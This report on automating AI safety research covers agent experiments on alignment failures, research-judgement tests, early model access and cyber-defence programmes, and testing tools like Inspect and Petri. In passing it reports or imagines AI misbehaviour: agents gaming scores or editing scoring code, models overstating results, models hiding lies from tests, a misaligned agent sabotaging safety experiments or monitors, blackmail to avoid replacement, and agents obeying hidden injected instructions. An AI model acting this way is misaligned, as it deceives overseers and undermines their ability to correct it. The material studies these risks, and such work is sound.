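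The ratings are a bigger source of doubt because they are judgements. Wehner rated each area after skimming papers and AI-written reports on it, then took a weighted average of those ratings and ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Wehner's ratings count for five-eighths of the result. The AI models were probably trained on many of the same arguments about safety research, so their agreement would be weak confirmation.

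A weighted average also lets a high rating on one factor make up for a low rating on another. Alignment theory gets over 70% of its points from needing hardly any computing power, but that is little help if nobody can tell whether an AI-written theory is any good. In pre-training, researchers with an agent that writes perfect code would still have to wait for large training runs. If an area's worst factor limits how much it can speed up, both alignment theory and pre-training will speed up less than these scores suggest.

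### Safety problems with a score

In 2026, several experiments tested how well AI does research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten safety problems on which progress could be scored. Each problem was an alignment failure, a way in which a model behaves badly, such as lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken belief or revealing private information. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU (the kind of chip used to train AI) and check the model's score. The agents shared their results and code so they could build on one another's methods.

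A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model's result from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method that closed half the gap on two tests but made no progress on a third would get a total of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest test. The study also rejected methods that significantly worsened a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

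For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then revise them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which score well by luck. At about $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the GPUs, while one researcher who used all eight hours was paid $1,200.

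The agents also performed about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea. But people had already decided which failures to work on and which tests to use, and those choices mattered. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve results on a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

A smaller experiment came closer to what an AI company does. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one scored 65% in an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions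 were almost equally safe overall.

### Judging which work is worth doing

Researchers also have to choose which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for safety research from poor ones. An AI system based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident in both scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

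Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model's result could have come from guessing, which could easily produce anywhere from 40% to 60% agreement on 92 pairs.

The models did poorly partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had answered the same question. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the weakness may be easy to fix.

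The researchers also found the task hard. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. A reader commenting on *TASTE* worked out that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work.

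AI models have similar trouble outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models found the same topics and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals lower than the real papers, especially on likelihood of success. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to read a new paper and propose five cheap follow-up experiments. About three in five of the larger models' proposals met its standard, but the proposals that agents picked as their favourites showed no sign of being better than the ones they wrote first.

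Poor judgement can ruin a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for analysing tables expects. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and further credits for GPUs. The original researchers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

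The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. They started with ideas much like the original researchers', but gave up on them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly said the drafts weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents used less than half of their AI budget. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

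The sample was only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and that this could have influenced their research. Even so, the two agents' papers were bad enough that more lenient graders would probably have rejected them too.

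The agents that reduced alignment failures and the agents that wrote these rejected papers both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain the difference in results. The most likely explanation is that the first group got a trustworthy score after every attempt, while the second group had to judge their own progress.

### The limits on capabilities research

Kirgis and colleagues' questions were at least as close to safety research as to capabilities research, so their study can't show which field AI helps more. Epoch AI tested a task that clearly belongs to capabilities research. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither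 model had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that came from rerunning experiments until one happened to do well. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models' reports overstated the results, so people had to check everything. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably learned about the human method during training, did better by partly rebuilding that method, but still fell short of the original.

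The models failed even though this task had a score, so a score alone isn't enough for them to succeed. The models had to improve on a strong existing method in an area where companies already had strong incentives to find the easy improvements. Chen and colleagues' agents started with small models that had a lot of room for improvement. They also needed much less computing, because 150 half-hour training runs take only 75 GPU-hours. Measurable safety problems may therefore be a better use of AI labour now than measurable capabilities problems, although two experiments with different designs can't settle this.

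AI has helped with some capabilities research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, given a short prompt, Sol chose the training settings and GPUs, then ran Luna's post-training. AI models have also improved at a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, earlier models mostly made minor changes to the record-holding entry, such as shortening its training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas.

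But such successes hadn't increased the overall rate of improvement by the summer of 2026. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected the history of seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including how fast people can train small models and how well they can compress text. None showed a clear acceleration, although AI had contributed to two of them.

None of these experiments measured how much AI speeds up either field. To compare the fields properly, researchers would have to test the same agents on safety and capabilities problems that are equally hard and equally easy to check, which nobody has done. The evidence so far supports Wehner's view that feedback matters a great deal, but it doesn't yet show that capabilities research will speed up first. In both fields, AI does well at some scored problems and poorly at choosing research directions. Capabilities research will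 probably gain more if more of its important work can be scored, unless a shortage of computing power holds it back.

### Whether the measurable problems are the important ones

The main objection to taking comfort in the agents' success on alignment failures is that nobody may be able to score progress on the decisive safety problems. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, leaving out scalable oversight and the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Some failures have no tests because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to test for. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

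A good score can also be misleading. Suppose an agent trains a chatbot until it no longer lies in any test. The chatbot may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests and still lie to its users. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested, but this only helps if they can measure that awareness reliably. They also cite Bowkis and co-authors, who argue that automated research could be dangerous on problems that people find hard to judge, because people might accept its mistakes. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitors caught these cases but might miss an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating.

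Some people go further and think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith disagrees and thinks it would be foolish to give up on such a powerful source of help before seriously trying to use it. Some of the work Carlsmith has in mind is easy to check, such as proving that software is secure. If AI could do this for enough of the world's software, it would be much harder for an AI system that escaped its developers' control to break into other computers. That would be valuable even if nobody had solved the conceptual problems.

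The ten alignment failures aren't trivial either. One is obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, which already endangers anyone who lets an agent read their email. If agents can take over much of the work on such problems, researchers will have more time for problems that can't be scored. A team that spends half its time on problems that can be scored could at most double the time it spends on the rest, and it would spend some of the time saved checking the agents' work.

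## Who gets to use new AI models first

A company's own staff usually start using a new AI model before anyone else, and in 2026 some had the strongest models for months before the public did. Safety researchers inside a company can start on the same day as its capabilities researchers, while those outside usually have to wait.

### From training to public release

The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a copy of text from Anthropic's website, the company began using an early version in February 2026 to look for security flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, when about 50 partner organisations also had access, but did not release it to the public.

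Anthropic had warned US officials about the model by early March, before the announcement, according to Axios reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to test the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the institute had also tested a newer version by mid-May. The dates for later users in the table come from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

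| Users | What they could use, and when |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | An early version of Mythos Preview by February 2026 |
| About 50 partner organisations | Mythos Preview by 7 April 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | A newer version of Mythos Preview by mid-May 2026 |
| About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview from June 2026, once they met security requirements |
| Vetted security professionals | A successor, Mythos 5.1, by October 2026 |
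| General public | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 by October 2026, with safeguards that block most cyber work |

Anthropic has since used at least one other model in this way. On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five ways to attack widely used software. Anthropic's staff had found them with an unreleased research model over "the past few months". Two models from one company are too few to establish a typical delay, but they show that internal use can last for months.

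It is harder to say how much research and code these models produce before release. The eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic doesn't show how much came from unreleased models, and no AI company seems to have published a figure that does. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a comparison that companies could make. It counts most of a company's research and engineering as automated once giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

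If a company's staff start using a model in February and the public gets it in June, the company's safety and capabilities researchers both start four months before their counterparts at universities. The delay therefore depends on a researcher's employer rather than their field. It probably hurts safety research more, because the most important capabilities research takes place inside the companies with the best models.

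The public version of a model may also refuse some safety research tasks. A researcher who wants to test whether a model could attack a hospital's network might find that the model's safeguards block the test. Company staff and approved testers can use versions with weaker safeguards, but an outside researcher may need special permission to use one, even after the public release.

Government testers may not see every model that a company uses internally. When Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper, the UK and US institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models companies used for their own research. If a company used a model for a year and never released it, the institutes might never test it. The UK institute's work on Mythos Preview shows that a government can test a model that isn't publicly available, but Mythos Preview already had users outside the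 company.

### Cyber defence as a trial of early access

Cyber defence offers the closest thing to a real trial of giving one group early access to a model. A model that finds flaws in a web browser can help developers fix them or criminals exploit them, just as automated experiments can help both safety and capabilities research. If defenders get the model first, they have a chance to fix the flaws before attackers find them.

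On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme whose first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, according to Quartz (2026). In June it added organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect over 100 million people.

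OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks who users are and lets approved defenders do more with its models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, two weeks after the release of GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* calls the cyber version the most permissive of OpenAI's security models. According to Neowin, OpenAI gave thousands of developers access to an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, while Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies.

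Defenders with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore had an advantage in what the model would do for them, even though it came out after the ordinary model. That kind of advantage can last as long as the safeguards on the public version hold, whereas a head start ends on release day. Anthropic now relies on it too. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with a programme for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access. Neither kind of advantage stops attackers from using another developer's model.

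### What the defenders found and fixed

Glasswing has the more detailed public results. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, and several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 and rated 400 of them serious.

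Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table's May figures for reports and patches are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that quotes the company's website. The November figures are from the website itself, which Anthropic updates from time to time (Anthropic, 2026).

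| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and the maintainers patched about three flaws a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three a day, maintainers would need about four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

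Not all of the findings need a patch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the widely used data transfer program curl, had received 45 reports through Glasswing and examined 34. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws. By contrast, outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. Curl is only one project, but the firms' figure also includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix or that someone else has already reported, so it is a poor guide to how many of the findings need new work from maintainers.

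The number of patches is disputed too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 of them since September. The ledger is probably out of date, because Anthropic updates it only in occasional batches. An earlier VulnCheck post gives the total on the website in September as 421, so by the website's count maintainers patched another 208 flaws in two months. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has been sceptical of Glasswing from the start, but it is right that Anthropic's two counts should agree. Even the higher count is small compared with the number of reports.

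### Where the work piled up

After an AI model finds a possible flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. Finding flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models went from finding under 20% of flaws on one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But by November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, about one in six. Anthropic wrote that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them.

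Maintainers were another bottleneck. They took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, businesses using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers took more than five months to patch 532. Anthropic attributes the gap largely to businesses fixing their own code, though the two groups' flaws may also have differed in difficulty. Better access to a model seems to matter less than having the authority and staff to act on what it finds.

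Even a large company can struggle to make use of early access. ProPublica obtained a recording of a meeting at Microsoft in mid-May, when about 50 employees had access to Mythos Preview. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A manager told engineers to treat 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up. But the SharePoint team expected to work on the critical flaws first, move to the important ones in August, and leave roughly 300 moderate flaws until after that.

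Microsoft fixed many more flaws than usual, releasing over 200 patches in June and over 600 in July. It fixed the most dangerous flaws first, which is sensible when engineers are short of time. But Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, warned that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. So companies may have to fix many more minor flaws than they used to.

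In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company started a programme that sends engineers to help defend infrastructure such as power grids, and introduced a free scanner that proposes patches for open-source software. Many defenders would probably have benefited more from extra people and better repair tools than from an earlier start.

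### How soon attackers caught up

No single date marks when attackers caught up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CX Today reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the two models similarly capable in cyber tests, which include a simulated 32-step attack on a company that would take an expert about 20 hours. But OpenAI's safeguards limited what ordinary users could do with GPT-5.5. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without such safeguards.

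The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the first of two November assessments with its annual report on 3 November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched over a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, but the NCSC warned of one in the coming months.

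Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They used programs designed for authorised security tests, together with cheap open models or access that resellers had obtained illegally.

If September is when AI-assisted attacks became common, Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about five months. But the rise in attacks doesn't show that attackers had a model as capable as Mythos Preview by then. They were succeeding with weaker models because many organisations hadn't fixed known weaknesses. Finding thousands of new flaws does little to protect organisations that haven't installed patches that are already available.

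VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't show whether the early window prevented any attacks.

Defenders may now have less time to prepare for harder attacks as well. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC said on 1 December that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated attack, and it advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet.

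### Letting safety researchers go first

Wehner, whose forecast suggested that AI will speed up most capabilities research before safety research, proposes that companies change the order by using each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Hobbhahn suggests that companies' security teams get new models three months before customers. This would also let defenders go first, but it wouldn't restrict a company's own capabilities researchers. Glasswing doesn't restrict them either, since its rules are about access for outsiders.

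Wehner also wants companies to commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. If a company with 100,000 AI chips reserved 10%, its safety researchers could always use 10,000 of them. The two proposals would work well together, because a month of exclusive access to the best model isn't much use to a team without the computing power to run its experiments. The reserved computing power would also remain useful after the month ended.

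Neither proposal would do much for safety researchers at universities or nonprofits unless companies included them. Companies could vet outside safety researchers and give them early access, much as they now do for security professionals. Glasswing suggests early access would help most when researchers could act on their findings. A company's safety team can retrain a model that lies to its users, while an outside team can usually only report the problem and hope the company fixes it.

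The obvious objection is the commercial cost. This might be fairly low if only capabilities researchers had to wait the month, because they could keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 1.2 times as fast, they would lose about six days of progress. Safety researchers would gain only about six days too, assuming the same speed-up. The cost would be much higher if the company also delayed selling the model, especially when a competitor might release a similar one within weeks. Anthropic accepted this kind of cost when it kept Mythos Preview off the market because it thought a general release would be dangerous. A company might not do the same for a model that seemed safe to sell.

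Deciding what counts as safety research is also difficult. If an agent working for the safety team writes code that makes the company's experiments run twice as fast, the capabilities team could use that code the following month. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it safer, but also more profitable. A company could agree in advance on a list of permitted projects, but it would have an incentive to include its favourites.

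It's also unclear when the month should start. Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and by May a version could solve a test that no model had solved before. If every new version started another month, capabilities researchers might rarely get to use the latest one, but if only the first version counted, safety researchers could spend their month on a much weaker model.

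Giving safety researchers a new model first also means they rely on it when people know least about it. Clymer and colleagues warn that an AI agent with the wrong goals could falsify the results of safety experiments or put bugs in the code. The company might not find this out until the agent had helped to build its monitoring system. Companies can reduce the risk by watching their agents more closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its strongest agents and is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running them with weaker protections. A safety team could also start with work that is easy to check. The risk isn't a reason to let capabilities researchers go first, since they would be using the same untested model, possibly to train its successor.

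Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had kept its promise. Records of which team used which model, and on how many chips, would help, but the company owns them. A company could also meet a target for computing power by counting work it would have done anyway, such as filtering harmful requests to its chatbot. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could keep testing the models companies use internally, and interview or survey their technical staff. Their aim is to reveal dangerous capabilities, but the same interviews could show whether capabilities researchers had started using a model early.

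No leading AI company appears to have publicly committed to letting safety researchers use its new models first. OpenAI came closest to reserving computing power for safety research in July 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. The team aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and journalists reported that the team had never received the promised share.

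## Preparing tools and data for automated safety research

A safety team with early access to a new AI model and plenty of computing power still has to get the model working on the team's research problems. The team can do much of this before the model exists by writing tests, building software and deciding which experiments to run.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four kinds of intervention that could make a useful AI application arrive sooner. The table gives an example of each from safety research and shows which steps of the adoption lag it would mainly shorten.

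| Intervention | Example in safety research | Steps it would shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Better data and ways to grade results | A test that scores how often a model lies | Trust, acceptance |
| Software built around a model | A program that lets an agent train a small model and see its score | Learning, fitting the tool into existing work |
| Computing power | Money for experiments as soon as a new model is out | Access |
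| Removing barriers outside AI | Clear documentation and a team used to delegating | Awareness, learning, fitting the tool into existing work |

### Tests and data

Researchers mostly publish the experiments that worked. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that researchers also save and share their working notes and conversations, so that developers can train future models on them. Notes might show, for example, why a team kept going with an idea after a disappointing first result. The agents that wrote two rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues dropped their ideas too early. Training on such notes might help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

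An automatically scored test can speed up work because developers can train a model against it and may also compete for the highest score. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore think a prize for designing better tests may sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn (2025) expects that researchers will have to choose between thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand any of them. To choose well, they would need many different measures, including some that are hard for an AI system to game.

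Even a large set of tests can mislead people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. Researchers can test its honesty or examine its internal activity, but they must then judge how much the results matter. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so ten experiments that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people could produce a convincing but false argument that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent tried to deceive them. Tests prepared in advance therefore help most with problems that people already know how to measure.

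### Software that agents can use

Hobbhahn wants safety teams to build pipelines that can use each new model on the day it arrives. Coding tools such as Cursor already work roughly like this, since they improve as soon as their makers add a better model. In a pipeline, AI follows a procedure that people designed, which is much easier than coming up with new research. In April 2025, Hobbhahn thought many safety pipelines were already feasible.

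One of Hobbhahn's examples is a pipeline for a company that wants to use a new model to watch its other agents for signs of sabotage. Before the model is ready, the safety team prepares tests of whether it would cooperate with a misbehaving agent and whether it deliberately does badly on evaluations. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and, if the model passes, starts using it as a monitor. Hobbhahn guesses that companies already have pipelines like this for capabilities work, such as making a smaller and cheaper version of each new model.

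*Automating AI safety* (Shinkle et al., 2025) proposes smaller projects that would each take between a week and three months. In the paper's tests, agents made minor mistakes with PyTorch, a very popular machine-learning library, but often fundamentally misunderstood how interpretability software worked. Few people use this software, so the models' training data probably included much less of it.

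They suggest putting all of a package's code and instructions into one file that an agent can read. An agent could also try real tasks with the package and write a guide to the mistakes it made. The researchers could then check whether a fresh agent does better with the guide. A third project is a sandbox, a ready-made experiment in which an agent can change the method but not the code that scores it. Without this protection, agents sometimes changed the scoring code while fixing an error, which could make a bad method look good.

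Shinkle and colleagues would prioritise tests of how well agents use safety software, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the guides help. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) have since built one for interpretability, *SAEScientist-Bench*. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An agent has to search 131,072 features for the one that best matches a concept, such as the Portuguese language. It can write texts in Portuguese and English texts about Portugal, see which features respond to each, and submit one.

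Across 20 such tasks, the best of ten agents scored 65.8 overall, and features chosen by experts scored 85.6. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. But when Tan and colleagues strengthened the chosen feature to see whether the model would write more about the concept, the best agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. A team can therefore let agents search for features and have people check what the features do.

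### Proposals, budgets and teams

Hobbhahn thinks that if agents become able to run whole experiments, some researchers should spend more of their time writing proposals for them. This works better when many experiments can run at once than when each result determines the next step. Written proposals are probably also more useful for problems where progress is hard to measure. Agents that reduced measurable alignment failures did about as well without human ideas as with them, but AI models have been poor at judging which safety projects are worth doing.

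Funders can also plan a budget in advance. Hobbhahn imagines an organisation with $2.5 million to automate one kind of safety work. It would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on computing for experiments, and $400,000 on a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, up to $200,000. If the results improved predictably with each doubling, the funder would pay for larger runs. If not, it would close the organisation or try something else at a similar price.

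Teams may also need to change how they work. *Building AI Research Fleets* (Goldhaber and Hoogland, 2025) describes an "institutional overhang", in which AI can already do more than organisations know how to use it for. It draws an analogy with the assembly line, which split a craftsman's job into many simple ones instead of replacing the craftsman with a machine. A laboratory might similarly divide a project among agents that each read papers, run experiments or check results, with each researcher managing a group of agents.

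For now, Goldhaber and Hoogland recommend that teams improve existing routines step by step instead of planning an ideal automated laboratory. They advise each team to keep its documentation up to date, make one person responsible for automation, try new ways of working with agents, and share the results with other teams. They also advise tolerating some mistakes while the team learns, but not trusting AI-written code blindly.

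Goldhaber and Hoogland support this mostly with comparisons to factories and trading firms, not with measurements of research teams. The general point is still plausible, because owners of steam-powered factories gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their machines. Goldhaber and Hoogland also think the leading AI companies have already reorganised, with engineers who work across projects and separate teams that maintain shared software. If so, much of this preparation would help outside safety groups catch up with those companies rather than get ahead of them.

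### Inspect, Petri and interpretability libraries

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, in May 2024. It runs a test the same way on models from different companies, scores the answers and keeps detailed records. AISI reported over 50 contributors later that year, including AI companies and other governments' safety institutes. By June 2026 there were more than 240, and a companion collection held over 200 ready-made tests. AISI counts contributors to the code, so the contributor figures don't show how many people use Inspect regularly.

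Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own testing software. It told AISI that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure places for agents to run code. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. In June 2026 AISI also published an Engineering Playbook, which explains how to set up the infrastructure around the tests, including how to isolate untrusted code and control what a laboratory spends on models.

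Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI to do most of the work of testing AI models. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then fills in the details, simulates the users and tools, and exchanges messages with the model being tested. A judge model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Petri runs on Inspect, as The Decoder reported, so Anthropic didn't have to build the whole tool from scratch.

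Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 situations. Researchers can vary one detail at a time because changing a situation takes only minutes. For example, Anthropic found that models acting as company agents sometimes tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

By January 2026 the library had 181 situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that two auditors each put every tested model through all of them, producing 362 conversations per model, and that three judges scored each conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

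Interpretability libraries let researchers record and change a model's internal activity while it runs. TransformerLens lets researchers study different models with the same commands, but Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp* that someone has to adapt it by hand to each new model design. Another library, NNsight, works with the original model but doesn't standardise the commands. Dumas wrote nnterp to provide a standard interface. TransformerLens has over 2,900 stars on GitHub, according to skills.sh's *transformer lens interpretability*, but people often star projects they never use.

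The website Neuronpedia saves researchers some of the work of finding features, and in 2026 it let them search more than 50 million features and similar patterns inside models. Agents can use it too, because it has accepted requests from other programs since March 2024. All of these interpretability tools need access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can generally use them only on models with downloadable weights. Petri, by contrast, can test any model that accepts messages.

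### From a new model to a first result

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a newly released model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Without prepared tools, the group has to invent a company, write its emails and build a simulated email system for the model to use. It then runs the model many times, reads the conversations and counts the threats. If the model seems to have noticed that the company is fake, the group has to revise the emails and repeat the test.

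With Petri, the group describes the situation in a few sentences and the auditor model does most of the remaining work. The timings in the table are invented for illustration.

| Task | Working days without prepared tools | Working days with Inspect and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the new model to the testing software | 2 | 0.5 |
| Decide what to test and write the situations | 2 | 1 |
| Build the company, its emails and its tools | 8 | 0 |
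| Run the conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Read and score them | 5 | 1 |
| Make the situations more realistic and repeat | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 6 |

In this example the tools save 19 working days, or nearly a third of a three-month head start. The saving would be smaller if the group had tested an earlier model by hand, because the group could reuse the old emails. Two-thirds of the remaining time goes into reading conversations and making the test more realistic, which still need human judgement.

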